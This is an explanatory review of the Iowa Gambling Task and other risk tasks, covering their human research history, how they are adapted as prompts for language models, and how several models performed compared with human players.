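# Measuring risk preference and learning from delayed losses in language-model agents

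## What are delayed-loss tasks, and what can they measure?

A delayed-loss task is a test of repeated choice in which the option with larger immediate rewards is worse in the long run, because it also brings losses that appear only after some wins. Psychologists use such tasks, along with balloon-pumping games and simple bets, to study how people treat risk and learn from bad outcomes. The standard example is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws repeatedly from four decks of cards, two that lose money on average and two that gain it. Researchers now give the same tasks to large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and treat the models' choices as evidence of risk preference or learning. That interpretation depends on what the tasks measure in people, which is still quite uncertain after three decades of human studies.

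### The patients behind the Iowa Gambling Task

The task began as a clinical test. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, can severely impair a person's everyday decisions while leaving intelligence intact, and in the early 1990s neurologists had no laboratory test that detected the problem. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes a patient, E.V.R., who kept deciding against his own interest and did not learn from his mistakes. He had perfect scores on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, an established test of problem-solving, and solved social problems described to him in words about as well as healthy people did. The team wanted a test closer to real-life decisions, with rewards, penalties and no way to calculate the right answer exactly.

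Each player received a $2,000 loan of play money and sat in front of four decks that looked identical. Players were told to take one card at a time from any deck and make as much profit as possible, but not that the game would stop after 100 cards. Every card paid something and some also carried a penalty, but players learned the amounts only after turning the card.

The players were 44 healthy adults, E.V.R., six patients with similar damage, and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy adults tried all four decks, preferred the two that paid more for a while, then switched to the two that paid less and only occasionally went back. The nine patients with damage elsewhere scored no differently from the healthy adults, although several had memory defects. E.V.R. and the patients with similar damage started the same way but kept returning to the high-paying decks. After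 a large loss, they avoided a deck for only a few cards. The team retested E.V.R. a month later, again the next day, and again after six months, and his play did not change, whereas healthy players improved with repetition.

Bechara and colleagues considered whether the patients were too sensitive to reward, not sensitive enough to punishment, or insensitive to future consequences of either kind. To separate these explanations, the team reversed the schedule so that the penalty came immediately and the reward came later. The patients' choices then followed the immediate penalty more than the later reward, which fits neither oversensitivity to reward nor insensitivity to punishment. The team concluded that the patients had "myopia" for the future. The reversed version was still unpublished in 1994. The group returned to the same three explanations, again using a variant of the task, in *Characterization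 of the decision-making deficit of patients with ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions* (2000).

### The payoffs, and a run of deck B

The table below follows the version of the task's card-by-card payoff schedule printed in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Lin, Chiu and colleagues, 2007), and adds a running total after eight cards, calculated from that schedule. All amounts are in dollars.

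| Deck | Paid per card | Won in ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Lost in ten cards | Net after eight cards | Net after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000 | five, of 150 to 350 | 1,250 | +150 | −250 |
| B | 100 | 1,000 | one, of 1,250 | 1,250 | +800 | −250 |
| C | 50 | 500 | five, of 50 | 250 | +250 | +250 |
| D | 50 | 500 | one, of 250 | 250 | +400 | +250 |

The disadvantageous decks, A and B, give large rewards but produce a net loss on average. The advantageous decks, C and D, give small rewards but produce a net gain on average. Penalties are frequent in A and C and rare in B and D.

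A player who draws only from deck B wins $100 on each of the first eight cards with no losses. She is then $800 ahead, twice what eight cards from deck D would have brought her, and on that record B is the best deck. The ninth card pays $100 but also carries a $1,250 loss, which brings her total to minus $350. The tenth card raises it to minus $250. A player who rotated through the decks in order would not reach that ninth card until the 34th of 100 draws. Someone who tried B five or six times and moved on might never see it, and would have no reason to think the deck was bad.

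So a player can have good reasons to choose B early on. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, use this point to criticize the usual scoring, which counts every draw from A or B as a bad choice, starting with the first card. They instead count a choice as advantageous if it is from one of the two decks with the best average for that player so far.

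Published descriptions of the schedule do not quite agree. Maia and McClelland place deck B's first loss after nine clean wins, which would make it the tenth card, while Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, put it on the ninth, as Lin and colleagues do. The later variants differ by much more. Steingroever, Fridberg and colleagues (2015), in *Data from 617 Healthy Participants Performing the Iowa Gambling Task*, pooled ten studies and found three schedules among them:

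- The first keeps a fixed order of cards and lets the loss in deck C vary between $25, $50 and $75.
- The second holds the loss in deck C at $50 and shuffles the order of wins and losses.
- The third makes the bad decks worse and the good decks better as the game goes on. Ten cards from a bad deck cost $250 net at first and $1,000 by the sixth block of ten, while the gain from a good deck rises from $250 to $375.

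The games also varied in length, with 95, 100 or 150 draws. Of these differences, shuffling matters most because it can break up the opening run of wins that makes deck B attractive. Readers can't tell from the name "Iowa Gambling Task" alone whether the decks were shuffled, and shuffling can determine the result.

### Three things called risk

People use "risk" for at least three situations that these tasks can mix together. In a bet on a coin toss, the player knows the odds, and the only issue is how much the outcomes vary. In a game with unmarked decks, the player has to learn the odds by drawing. In a sequence like deck B's, the losses come late, after the player has come to like the option through a run of wins. The Iowa task combines unknown odds with late losses, so poor play on it isn't direct evidence of how someone would treat the coin toss.

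"Late" and "delayed" here refer to later draws, not calendar time, since the whole game takes one sitting. In the original task, the evidence about deck B comes late. Maia and McClelland point out that each card's win and loss arrive together, so no choice carries a loss that shows up only afterwards. A bad deck just offers worse chances on each draw. They argue that someone who cared only about the next outcome could therefore still play well, so short-sightedness alone does not explain why the patients failed.

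Maia and McClelland suggest instead that the patients have trouble giving up a response they learned from early wins. In earlier experiments, patients with frontal damage learned which of two patterns earned points, and then the experimenters reversed the rule. The patients could report the change but went on responding as before. Maia and McClelland also cite a study by Fellows and Farah that reordered the cards within each deck to remove the early advantage of the $100 decks. Patients with ventromedial damage then performed about as well as healthy controls. The myopia account does not easily explain this result, because the reordered decks cost exactly as much in the long run as the original ones.

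Two definitions make it easier to see what the decks can reveal about risk in the coin-toss sense. *Expected value* is the average payoff of an option, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A card from deck B brings a net gain of $100 nine times in ten and a net loss of $1,150 once in ten:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,150 = −25

Deck A also averages minus $25 a card, and C and D average plus $25. *Risk preference* is a lasting tendency to accept or avoid spread in outcomes when the expected value is the same. Someone who regularly takes a sure $50 over an even chance of $100 or nothing avoids spread, and someone who regularly takes the gamble seeks it. A *risk-neutral* player chooses by expected value alone, so he is indifferent between the two.

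The Iowa task is badly suited to measuring risk preference in this sense because the decks with worse average outcomes also vary more. The standard deviation of a single card is roughly $135 for deck A and $375 for deck B, against $25 for C and $75 for D. A player who avoids A and B may dislike losing money on average or may dislike big swings, and the draws will look the same either way. Tomb and colleagues, whose experiment Maia and McClelland describe, separated these explanations by giving the good decks, C and D, the higher variance. Players still clearly preferred the good decks, so healthy people do not seem to avoid A and B just because of the swings.

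A and B have the same expected value and very different spread, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of spread, because they also differ in how often players lose money. Healthy players are very sensitive to that frequency.

### One score, several explanations

Researchers usually summarize a game by its *net score*, the share of draws from advantageous decks minus the share from disadvantageous decks. The score runs from −1 for a player who draws only from A and B to +1 for a player who draws only from C and D. Picking decks at random gives about 0.

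Different players can score 0, though. One chooses at random throughout. Another takes fifty cards from the bad decks, works out which decks are better, and takes the remaining fifty from the good ones. A third alternates between B and D all game because both nearly always pay. Only the second has learned anything about the decks' averages, and the score doesn't distinguish that player from the other two.

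A low score has at least four ordinary explanations. The player may be learning slowly and still be finding out about deck B when the game ends. She may like big wins enough to accept the losses. She may have noticed the $1,250 loss but given it less weight after another run of $100 cards. Or she may be choosing at random. Scoring the game in blocks of twenty draws helps somewhat, because a slow learner's score should rise from block to block while a random player's should stay flat. A taste for big wins and a short memory are harder to tell apart, because either can keep a player choosing deck B until the end.

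Experiments give some support to the worry about attention and memory. Hawthorne and Pierce (2015), in *Disadvantageous Deck Selection in the Iowa Gambling Task*, had some players monitor numbers while they drew cards. Those players were less aware of the size of gains and losses than other players, and they chose deck B more. Monitoring numbers presumably did not increase their preference for risk. Even when players respond to outcomes, the original design does not separate learning from rewards and learning from punishments. *Test-retest reliability of the play-or-pass version of the Iowa Gambling Task* evaluates a variant that other researchers built to separate them.

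The same explanations apply to a language model, but "learning" means something different. A model that improves over 100 draws is usually doing *in-context learning*, which means it adapts to earlier outcomes shown in its prompt (the text it receives) while its weights (the internal numbers set by training) stay the same. A model that keeps drawing from deck B may be using those outcomes poorly, or it may be using them well and still favouring the large rewards.

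### What healthy players do

People's net scores only weakly predict their scores a month later, though they should predict them well if the net score reflected a lasting trait. In *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task*, Sullivan-Toole, Haines and colleagues (2022) tested 50 undergraduates twice, about a month apart, and found a correlation of .37 between the two sets of scores, with a 95% confidence interval from .04 to .63. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the first score predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that it didn't help predict it.) They scored the share of draws from good decks, which ranks players the same way as the net score. Earlier studies that they cite found correlations of .27 to .35 over two or three weeks, and .36 to .61 on the same day. *Cognitive chicken or the emotional egg?* cites clinical guidelines under which a correlation must exceed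 .75 to be acceptable.

Part of the problem is that the task works properly only the first time, because players who have learned what deck B does still know it when they play again. Practice effects show up even years later. Also, tasks that produce dependable differences between groups often do so because people within each group behave alike, which leaves little stable variation for ranking individuals. The task can therefore be good at distinguishing E.V.R. from a healthy control but poor at distinguishing healthy people from one another. Some of the underlying behaviour does seem steadier than the summary score. When Sullivan-Toole and colleagues fitted a learning model to both sessions together, its parameters correlated at .64 to .82 between sessions, partly because their method corrects for measurement noise.

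A more basic problem is that many healthy players do not avoid deck B. Lin and colleagues split the task in two, giving one group of 24 players two copies each of decks A and C, and another 24 two copies each of B and D. The first group moved to deck C quickly, and 20 of the 24 finished the first hundred draws ahead. Over 200 draws, the second group drew from B about as often as from D, although they met the $1,250 loss eight times on average. Only three of the 24 were ahead after the first hundred draws and seven after the second.

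Lin and colleagues argue that people follow the frequency of wins and losses. Decks B and D each come out ahead on nine cards in ten, so a player who stays after a win and leaves after a loss treats them alike. This also explains the group that seemed to play well. Deck C's $50 penalty only cancels the $50 win, so deck C never produces a net loss, while deck A does on half its cards. A player who tracked averages would prefer C to A, but so would a player who simply hated losing.

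Chiu and colleagues found the same pattern in data that Maia and McClelland collected in 2004. In the group that followed the original Iowa procedure, players drew on average 14.4 cards from deck A, 27.0 from B, 30.7 from C and 28.0 from D. The net score is about +0.17, which looks like moderate success, but nearly all of it comes from choosing C over A. Players drew only about one more card in a hundred from D than from B, the pair separated only by their long-run average.

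Chiu and colleagues also doubt that anybody plays with foresight under such uncertainty. They report that 58 of 86 articles in a cross-cultural review fit choice by frequency, but those figures don't justify so broad a doubt. Maia and McClelland's other group, which answered more detailed questions during play, drew more cards from D than from B (32.6 versus 22.0), a statistically significant difference. Horstmann, Villringer and Neumann (2012), in *Iowa Gambling Task*, propose a more moderate view, that long-run outcome and the frequency of gains and losses both influence choice.

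Healthy people vary so much in how they play the Iowa Gambling Task that a human baseline is hard to set. *Performance of healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* (2013), which draws on two literature reviews and eight data sets, reports that healthy people often prefer the decks with infrequent losses, have idiosyncratic patterns of choice, and do not reliably switch decks less often as the game goes on. Bull, Tippett and Addis (2015) note in *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* that standard criteria class many healthy people as impaired. Overman and Pierce (2013) report in *Iowa Gambling Task with non-clinical participants* that scores also depend on how the experimenter runs the game, including the use of real cards and the number of trials. A finding that a model does worse than humans on this task is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies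 the human sample and how the game was run.

Finally, players often know more than their choices show. In 1997, the Iowa group claimed that healthy people start making good choices before they can explain them, guided by bodily signals of emotion. This is called the somatic marker hypothesis. The 1997 study asked open-ended questions, such as what players knew about the game. Maia and McClelland instead asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the one they would pick if they had to stay with it. They asked these questions after the first 20 draws and every ten draws after that. At every check, most players could identify one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far, and the number who could do this tended to be higher than the number who chose from those decks.

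Maia and McClelland suggest that some players were still exploring or were taking risks on purpose. Some patients with frontal damage also keep drawing from decks they can correctly identify as bad. A draw from deck B therefore does not show that the player thinks B is a good deck, and the experimenter has to ask to find out. Asking may change how people play. Players who answered detailed questions drew from deck B 22 times on average, compared with 27 for those who answered open-ended ones. Chiu and colleagues suspect that the detailed questions drew attention to the deck's losses, but the difference was not statistically significant, with 20 players in each group.

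## How is a task built for people given to a language model?

To give a language model a card game built for people, researchers rewrite the game as text and have a small program act as the dealer. The program sends the model a description of the game and the results so far, reads the model's choice from its reply, works out the payoff, adds the result to the text, and sends it all again. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so its only information about the game is what the program puts in that text.

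### One round, step by step

Here is an invented prompt for the fourth round of an Iowa-style game:

> You will play a game with four boxes, numbered 1 to 4. Each time you open a box you earn points, and some openings also cost you points. You start with 2,000 points. Try to finish with as many as you can. Explain your choice briefly, then end with "Choice:" and one number.
>
> Round 1: you opened box 3. You earned 100 points and lost 0.
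>
> Round 2: you opened box 3. You earned 100 points and lost 0.
>
> Round 3: you opened box 1. You earned 50 points and lost 50.
>
> Your total is 2,200 points. This is round 4. Which box do you open?

The opening paragraph would normally go in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else. The rest is the record of past rounds and then the request for a choice. In this run the program has put deck B behind box 3 and deck C behind box 1, and the model can learn this only by playing.

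Suppose the model replies that box 3 has given the best results so far and ends with "Choice: 3". The program searches the reply for the word "Choice", takes the number after it, and looks up the next card in deck B, which gives 100 points with no loss. It then raises the total to 2,300, adds a line for round 4, and prompts the model again.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, ran 80 rounds much like this with each of five models. They replaced the decks with treasure chests to make it harder for a model to recall the published task. Their instructions also gave a generous hint by telling players that some chests were worse than others and that they could win by avoiding the worst ones. The human players got the same hint, so it doesn't obviously favour the models, but it makes both groups' scores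 hard to compare with scores from games without it.

### What the model gets to see

If the prompt includes the full history, a model can in principle add up each deck's gains and losses and compare the averages. If the program sends only the last outcome, the 1,250-point loss from deck B appears in the prompt for just one round. A model that returns to B two rounds later may be able to learn from losses but no longer has this one in its prompt.

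Giving the model the full history also makes it harder to compare with people fairly. In the study by Li and colleagues, human players saw each round's score and their running total but had to remember the rest, while the models had every round written out. People who are distracted during the Iowa task choose deck B more, so if a model outscores people, the written history may be part of the reason.

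A running total reflects old losses even when the prompt is short. It also shows whether the player is ahead or behind, which could change how they play. Someone who has fallen below the starting loan might gamble on an unlikely win to get back to even, whatever they think of the decks. Leaving the total out avoids this, but then the model has to do the sum itself, and arithmetic mistakes can look like poor learning.

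The value of exploring depends on how many rounds are left. Trying an unfamiliar deck makes sense with 70 draws left but is pointless on the last one, unless the player already expects that deck to be better. Li and colleagues hid the number of rounds in the Iowa game, as the original experimenters did. The instructions printed in *Cross-Centaur* (2026) for a game with four changing options include the number of choices, 50, at the start. Models in two studies may switch between options at different rates simply because only one study disclosed the number of rounds.

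### Getting a usable answer

The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. At 0 the model always takes the most probable word, so a hundred runs of the same prompt should give the same answer and count as one observation. At higher settings the answers vary, and in a learning game that variation can look like exploration. In practice, temperature seems to have little effect. Li and colleagues saw the same broad patterns in GPT-4o at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports very little effect on repeated choices.

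A researcher who can run the model directly can also read the probability of each answer instead of sampling. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with four small open models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. The method removes sampling noise, but it works well only if the model is likely to reply with a valid answer. Valid answers typically had 98% of the probability on their card task but about 4% on their balloon task, because the models rarely replied to the balloon task with a bare number. The balloon scores therefore reflect only a small share of the replies the models would have given.

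Letting the model reason before it answers probably matters more than temperature, because the model can then calculate averages in its reply. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) tested language models on seven psychology tasks in *CogBench*. They limited answers to a single token (a word or a piece of one) by ending the prompt partway through a sentence. When they allowed up to 300 tokens of reasoning, some models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation ignored the required format or produced chaotic text.

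Researchers must also decide whether the record includes the model's earlier reasoning. Li and colleagues included it in a card-sorting task but not in the Iowa game. Without it, a plan made in round 1 to try every chest five times is not available to the model in round 2.

Some replies contain no usable choice. The researcher can drop them, ask again, or give them a value. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a choice between a safe amount and a lottery, scored 1 for safe, 0 for the lottery, and 0.5 for replies that showed no preference. If 100 replies include 60 safe choices, 20 lotteries and 20 refusals to choose, dropping the refusals gives a safe rate of 75%, and coding them as 0.5 gives 70%. The gap grows with more refusals, because coding them as 0.5 makes the model look closer to indifferent than it was when it did choose.

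### Choosing the label instead of the deck

Models often favour an option because of its name, such as "A" or "blue" (*label bias*), or its place in the list, such as first (*position bias*). If option A always comes first, researchers can't tell the two biases apart.

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, gives an extreme example. He asked Gemma 3 1B, a very small one-billion-parameter model, to choose between a blue path and a red path. The model's baseline preference for blue ranged from about 65% to 100% depending on the phrasing, and it also favoured whichever path came first. When Glover told it that earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays on the blue path but arrived safely on the red one, it chose red 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

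However, the model's choices were far from even within each order. With blue listed first, it chose red only 10% of the time. Half of the 40 runs used each order, so it must have chosen red about 95% of the time when red came first. Without the information about travellers, it never chose red when blue came first, and chose it about 40% of the time when red came first. The model evidently used this information, but its biases outweighed it when blue came first. Glover calls this a simplified Iowa task, but it was a single choice between described options, so it doesn't test learning from repeated outcomes.

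Larger models are much less prone to this, at least when there is a right answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from (A) to (D) and measured how much accuracy changed. The gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the small model's gap to 5.1 points. But on questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even when asked to reason step by step.

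These figures may understate the problem for gambling tasks. When a question has a right answer, knowing it can outweigh a model's mild preference for (A), but two gambles with the same expected value have no right answer to offset that preference. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that position bias is strongest when models judge responses of similar quality.

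In a repeated game, a small initial preference can also grow. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes a game in which options X and Y paid equally often. The models almost always tried X first, X sometimes paid, and they tended to stay with it. At one high-temperature setting, the choices averaged an even split, but the spread around that average was 0.36, twice the human figure, so many individual runs must have been lopsided. The same can happen with decks. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), the model strongly favoured certain decks in the first round of an Iowa game, before it had any results to learn from.

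The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, which means showing every option equally often in each position and under each label, so that the bias helps each option equally. If a model takes a gamble 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average of 60% is a fairer estimate than either figure, and the 40-point gap measures the bias. For example, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) presents the gamble as Option A on 45 of 90 trials.

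Models favour different positions, so correcting for a preference for the first option wouldn't work for all of them. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Llama models most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. According to *GYROval* (2026), reordering the options is the only workable fix for models that researchers access through a text interface, because neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning that the order is random eliminates the bias.

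Even so, researchers should report the results for each order, because an average can hide as much as Glover's 52% does. Balancing is harder in learning games, because each deck has to keep its label long enough for the model to learn which is which. Most of the balancing therefore has to happen across runs, and within any one run an early preference still affects which outcomes the model sees. In the emotion study, periodically shuffling the decks reduced the bias but did not remove it.

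The order of options can also differ between groups of models. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) includes an investment task with a safe exit and three bets of equal expected loss. The menu listed the safe exit last for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and first for models reached through a company's interface. Any difference between the two groups on this task could come partly from the order of the menu.

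### Balloons, cards and boxes

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the player pumps up a balloon on a screen. Each pump adds a little money to a temporary pot, and the player can stop and collect the pot at any time before the balloon bursts. The player doesn't know when it will burst, and loses the pot if it does. The standard score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

Coda-Forno and colleagues used three types of balloon, whose chance of bursting started at 1 in 8, 1 in 32 or 1 in 128 and rose with each pump. They replaced the balloons' colours with letters and shuffled which letter went with which risk. They used ten balloons of each type instead of 15 because some models could not process a longer record. They also counted every attempted pump, including those on burst balloons, because some models never stopped pumping and the standard score doesn't work in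 that case.

They found that models either took no risks at all or risked everything, but this may reflect a preference for one digit rather than an attitude to risk. Their printed prompt asks for 1 to skip and 0 to inflate, so a model that strongly prefers one digit would almost always skip or almost always inflate. Shuffling the balloons' letters does not control for this preference.

The Columbia Card Task states the risk openly. The player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards, what each gain card pays and what a loss card costs. Turning a loss card ends the round. Suppose there are two loss cards, a gain is worth 10 points and a loss costs 100. After ten gain cards, 20 gain cards and two loss cards remain, so the average value of turning one more is:

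(20/22) × 10 − (2/22) × 100 = 0

Every earlier card has a positive average value, so a risk-neutral player can stop at ten. But one prompt that Kocielnik and colleagues print adds that a loss card wipes out all the round's gains as well as imposing a penalty. With that rule and the same numbers, the risk-neutral player stops after four cards, which a researcher who overlooked the change would mistake for caution.

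In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many boxes there are of each colour, picks a colour, and bets 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95% of her points on it. Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the coloured boxes with chests of type F and type J, and asked for one number from 0 to 9 that stood for both the type and the bet. They ran eight phases of eight rounds, reset the score to 100 at the start of each phase, and told players the number of rounds.

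The original task offers the bets one after another, so an impulsive player can take an early one. Li, Zhang and colleagues showed all five at once because they thought this kind of impulsiveness does not apply to language models.

Always picking the more common type and betting 95% gives the highest average score. Even with a six-to-four split, each bet gains 20% of the stake on average. But one win and one loss at 95% turn 100 points into about 10. Smaller bets lower the average score but make scores vary less, so this task comes much closer than the Iowa game to isolating risk preference.

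### Deciding as you go, or in advance

The Columbia task has a "hot" version, in which players turn cards one at a time and see each result, and a "cold" version, in which they state in advance how many they will turn. Kocielnik and colleagues used the cold version and a similar form of the balloon task to test whether changing a model's internal activity changes the risks it takes. Committing in advance requires only one request per round. It also shows how many pumps the player intended, even when the balloon would have burst first. The standard balloon score excludes those cases, which come disproportionately from bold players.

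The cold version of the Columbia task can't detect how players react as the game unfolds. A risk-neutral player would stop at the same card in both versions, because all she learns along the way is that no loss card has turned up yet, and her plan already allows for that. Real players may take more risks after a run of gains, or become more cautious. Because the cold version misses these changes, it is of little use for studying delayed losses, where a run of wins makes the bad option attractive.

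The balloon task loses even more in the adaptation. Kocielnik and colleagues told the models what each pump earned and that the balloon would burst at an unknown point, then asked how many times they would pump. The models had no stated odds and no bursts to learn from, so a high number could reflect a taste for risk or just an assumption that the balloon would survive many pumps.

### What is a loss to a player that is paid nothing?

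In the study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the human players earned a fixed 15 yuan plus an amount that depended on their scores, for an average total of 30 yuan, while the models earned nothing. People often play for pretend money too, as in the original Iowa experiment, but they know what losing real money is like.

The simplest explanation is that points matter to a model only because the instructions make them the goal. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) describes a game in which players start with 500 points and are told to maximize their total. A model that then chooses by expected value may just be following instructions, and might choose differently without them. The psychophysics study instead asked models which option they would prefer, which leaves more room for a preference but gives the model no reason to favor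 one option over another.

The model may also be playing a role. In one prompt, Kocielnik and colleagues tell the model to answer in the first person as a study participant and not to mention being an AI. Its choices may then reflect a prediction, based on human writing about gambles, of what a participant would do.

Some researchers look for something closer to a stake the model feels. In the psychophysics study, models rate how they will feel if they win or lose a given sum, from −50 to 50, but a model could produce plausible ratings from human descriptions alone. Glover instead recorded patterns of internal activity associated with emotion and added them back while Gemma chose between the two paths. With the patterns added, good choices rose from 52% to 80% if Gemma also had the information about earlier travellers, and barely changed if it didn't. So a state of this kind can affect a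 choice, but because Glover added it himself, the experiment doesn't show that losing points would produce one.

Researchers can also leave the question open and treat risk preference purely as a pattern in choices, useful if it predicts further choices. This is probably the safest approach, although it leaves the size of a stake undefined. For a person, losing $1,250 of her own money is far worse than losing $12.50, while for a model both are numbers in a prompt. When Li, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores by a constant or added a constant to them, GPT-4o's choices stayed broadly the same. This supports the stability of the measurement, but people often become more careful when the stakes rise, and the model apparently did not.

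## Do language models learn to avoid losses that come late?

Large language models from 2024 and 2025 mostly learn to avoid the two losing decks of the Iowa Gambling Task, and by the end of the game several choose much better than university students. Small models often fail to learn, and a capable model can do badly when researchers change the prompt or the rules.

### Five models against 120 students

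Li and colleagues report the clearest case of language models learning to avoid late losses. They ran GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 120 times each and compared them with 120 students in Xi'an, China. Each student and each model run played 80 rounds of the treasure-chest game. The payoffs were new but kept the structure of the original decks, including how often each deck carried a penalty.

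All five models had higher net scores than the students. The statistical test pairs every student with every run of a model, and its results imply that the student scored higher in about 18% of pairings with GPT-4o, 8% with Gemini, and 5 or 6% with each of the other three. The gap between the students and the model was 1.1 standard deviations for GPT-4o and between 2.0 and 2.5 for the others. Claude had the highest median score, and o4-mini's scores varied least.

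The table shows what each group chose in the last ten rounds. The final column gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the share of good choices over the whole game.

| Player | Deck C (%) | Deck D (%) | Decks A and B (%) | Rise in good choices (points per round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 32.3 | 29.4 | 38.3 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 26.8 | 44.3 | 28.9 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 87.9 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
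| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.9 | 56.6 | 3.5 | 1.03 |
| o4-mini | 80.3 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9 | 39.3 | 2.8 | 0.88 |

Four of the five models had almost stopped drawing from the bad decks, A and B, by the end, so they had learned to avoid deck B, whose loss comes late, as well as deck A, whose frequent losses are easier to notice. GPT-4o still took 29% of its draws from the bad decks, not far from the students' 38%.

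The slopes are weaker evidence that the models learned faster. GPT-4o's slope is only slightly steeper than the students', and the reported tests show that each group improved, but they don't show that any model improved faster than the students. The slope of a straight line is also a rough measure of learning speed, because a player who finds the good decks in five rounds and keeps choosing them would have an almost flat line.

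Li and colleagues call the models "near-optimal" because four of them came close to two standard computer strategies for this kind of problem. One strategy favours options that have paid well or that it has rarely tried, and the other usually picks the best average so far but sometimes explores at random. Both are good general methods, but like the models, they have to learn the decks by drawing, so a player who already knew the decks could score higher.

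The written history probably helped the models. The hint, which probably helped all players, included a warning about bad chests and the statement that the computer "does not make you lose at random". Without that statement, a player might reasonably attribute deck B's one large penalty to bad luck.

Li and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the wording by running 19 variants with GPT-4o, ten times each. Some replaced the chests with investments or medical treatments, and others had the model play as a risk-taking or risk-averse person. GPT-4o mostly chose the good decks in every variant and preferred D to C. This supports the result for GPT-4o, but Li and colleagues did not run the variants on the other four models, which all had larger leads over the students.

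### Do people care less about how often they lose?

In the last ten rounds, the students split their good choices almost evenly between deck C, which has frequent small penalties, and deck D, whose penalties are rare, while each model leaned towards one or the other. Li and colleagues infer that the models are more sensitive than people to how often losses occur, but the human research on deck B gives good reason to doubt this.

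People can draw equally from the two good decks, C and D, and still be sensitive to how often a deck loses. In the data that Maia and McClelland collected in 2004, players also drew about equally from C and D, but they drew almost twice as often from B as from A. A and B lose the same amount in the long run, so the obvious explanation for that gap is how often each deck loses.

Comparing C with D is a poor test anyway, at least with the original payoffs, because a player who hates ending a round behind has no reason to avoid C. The 38% of late choices that the students made from A and B would be more useful evidence. If most of those came from B, the students cared a good deal about how often they lost. The study's tables separate C from D but not A from B.

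The models' preferences don't clearly show sensitivity to frequency either. Claude mostly chose deck D, which has rare losses, but o4-mini took 80% of its late draws from deck C, which has frequent ones. o4-mini may have avoided D because of its larger penalty. It may also have settled on the first good deck it found, since the two gain equally on average and switching offers little benefit. On the original schedule, D is ahead of C after eight cards but then takes its one large penalty, so a player who compares totals could settle on either deck, depending on when it compares them.

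Comparing 120 different people to 120 runs of one model is also problematic, because the students would look evenly split as a group even if half strongly preferred C and half strongly preferred D. When pooled, the five models also look fairly even, with 43% of their late draws from C and 49% from D. So the data show that each model had a typical favourite, which is a narrower finding than a difference in how people and models respond to losses.

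### Which players are in the comparison?

*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger human sample of 1,763 Chinese undergraduates. The task was a clinical version in which the rewards and losses change as the game goes on. The models were DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview, the last two from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each model played with a baseline prompt and with a prompt requesting step-by-step reasoning, and there were 48 simulated players for each of the six combinations of model and prompt.

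In two of those conditions, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview with the baseline prompt, the models repeated the same patterns of choice without adapting to the results. Zhang and colleagues judged that these models had failed to follow the instructions and excluded both conditions from further analysis. In the remaining conditions, they report that DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview finished with significantly higher winnings than the students as a whole. They do not report this for GLM-4-Flash, even with step-by-step reasoning.

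Excluding the two conditions makes sense for one part of the team's work, fitting equations that describe how players learn, because a player who repeats one pattern regardless of the results provides very little information for fitting them. But those conditions are also evidence about whether models learn to avoid late losses. They make up a third of the conditions and showed no learning, so leaving them out raises the models' average.

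As a hypothetical example, suppose the students' average net score is 0.30, the four remaining conditions average 0.60, and the two excluded ones average −0.20. The models would then lead by 0.30 after the exclusion, but by only about 0.03 with all six conditions included. Zhang and colleagues do not describe removing students who got stuck in the same way, and a sample of 1,763 undergraduates almost certainly included some.

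Whether a model fails can also depend on the prompt. GLM-Zero-Preview got stuck under one prompt and beat the average student under the other, so a single score for it on the Iowa Gambling Task would mean very little.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the models with the 48 students who had won the most, whom they call "experts", and found no significant difference in winnings. These students are the top 2.7%, a much harder standard than the whole sample. Some of them must have been lucky as well as good, because the team picked them using the same winnings it then compared with the models' winnings.

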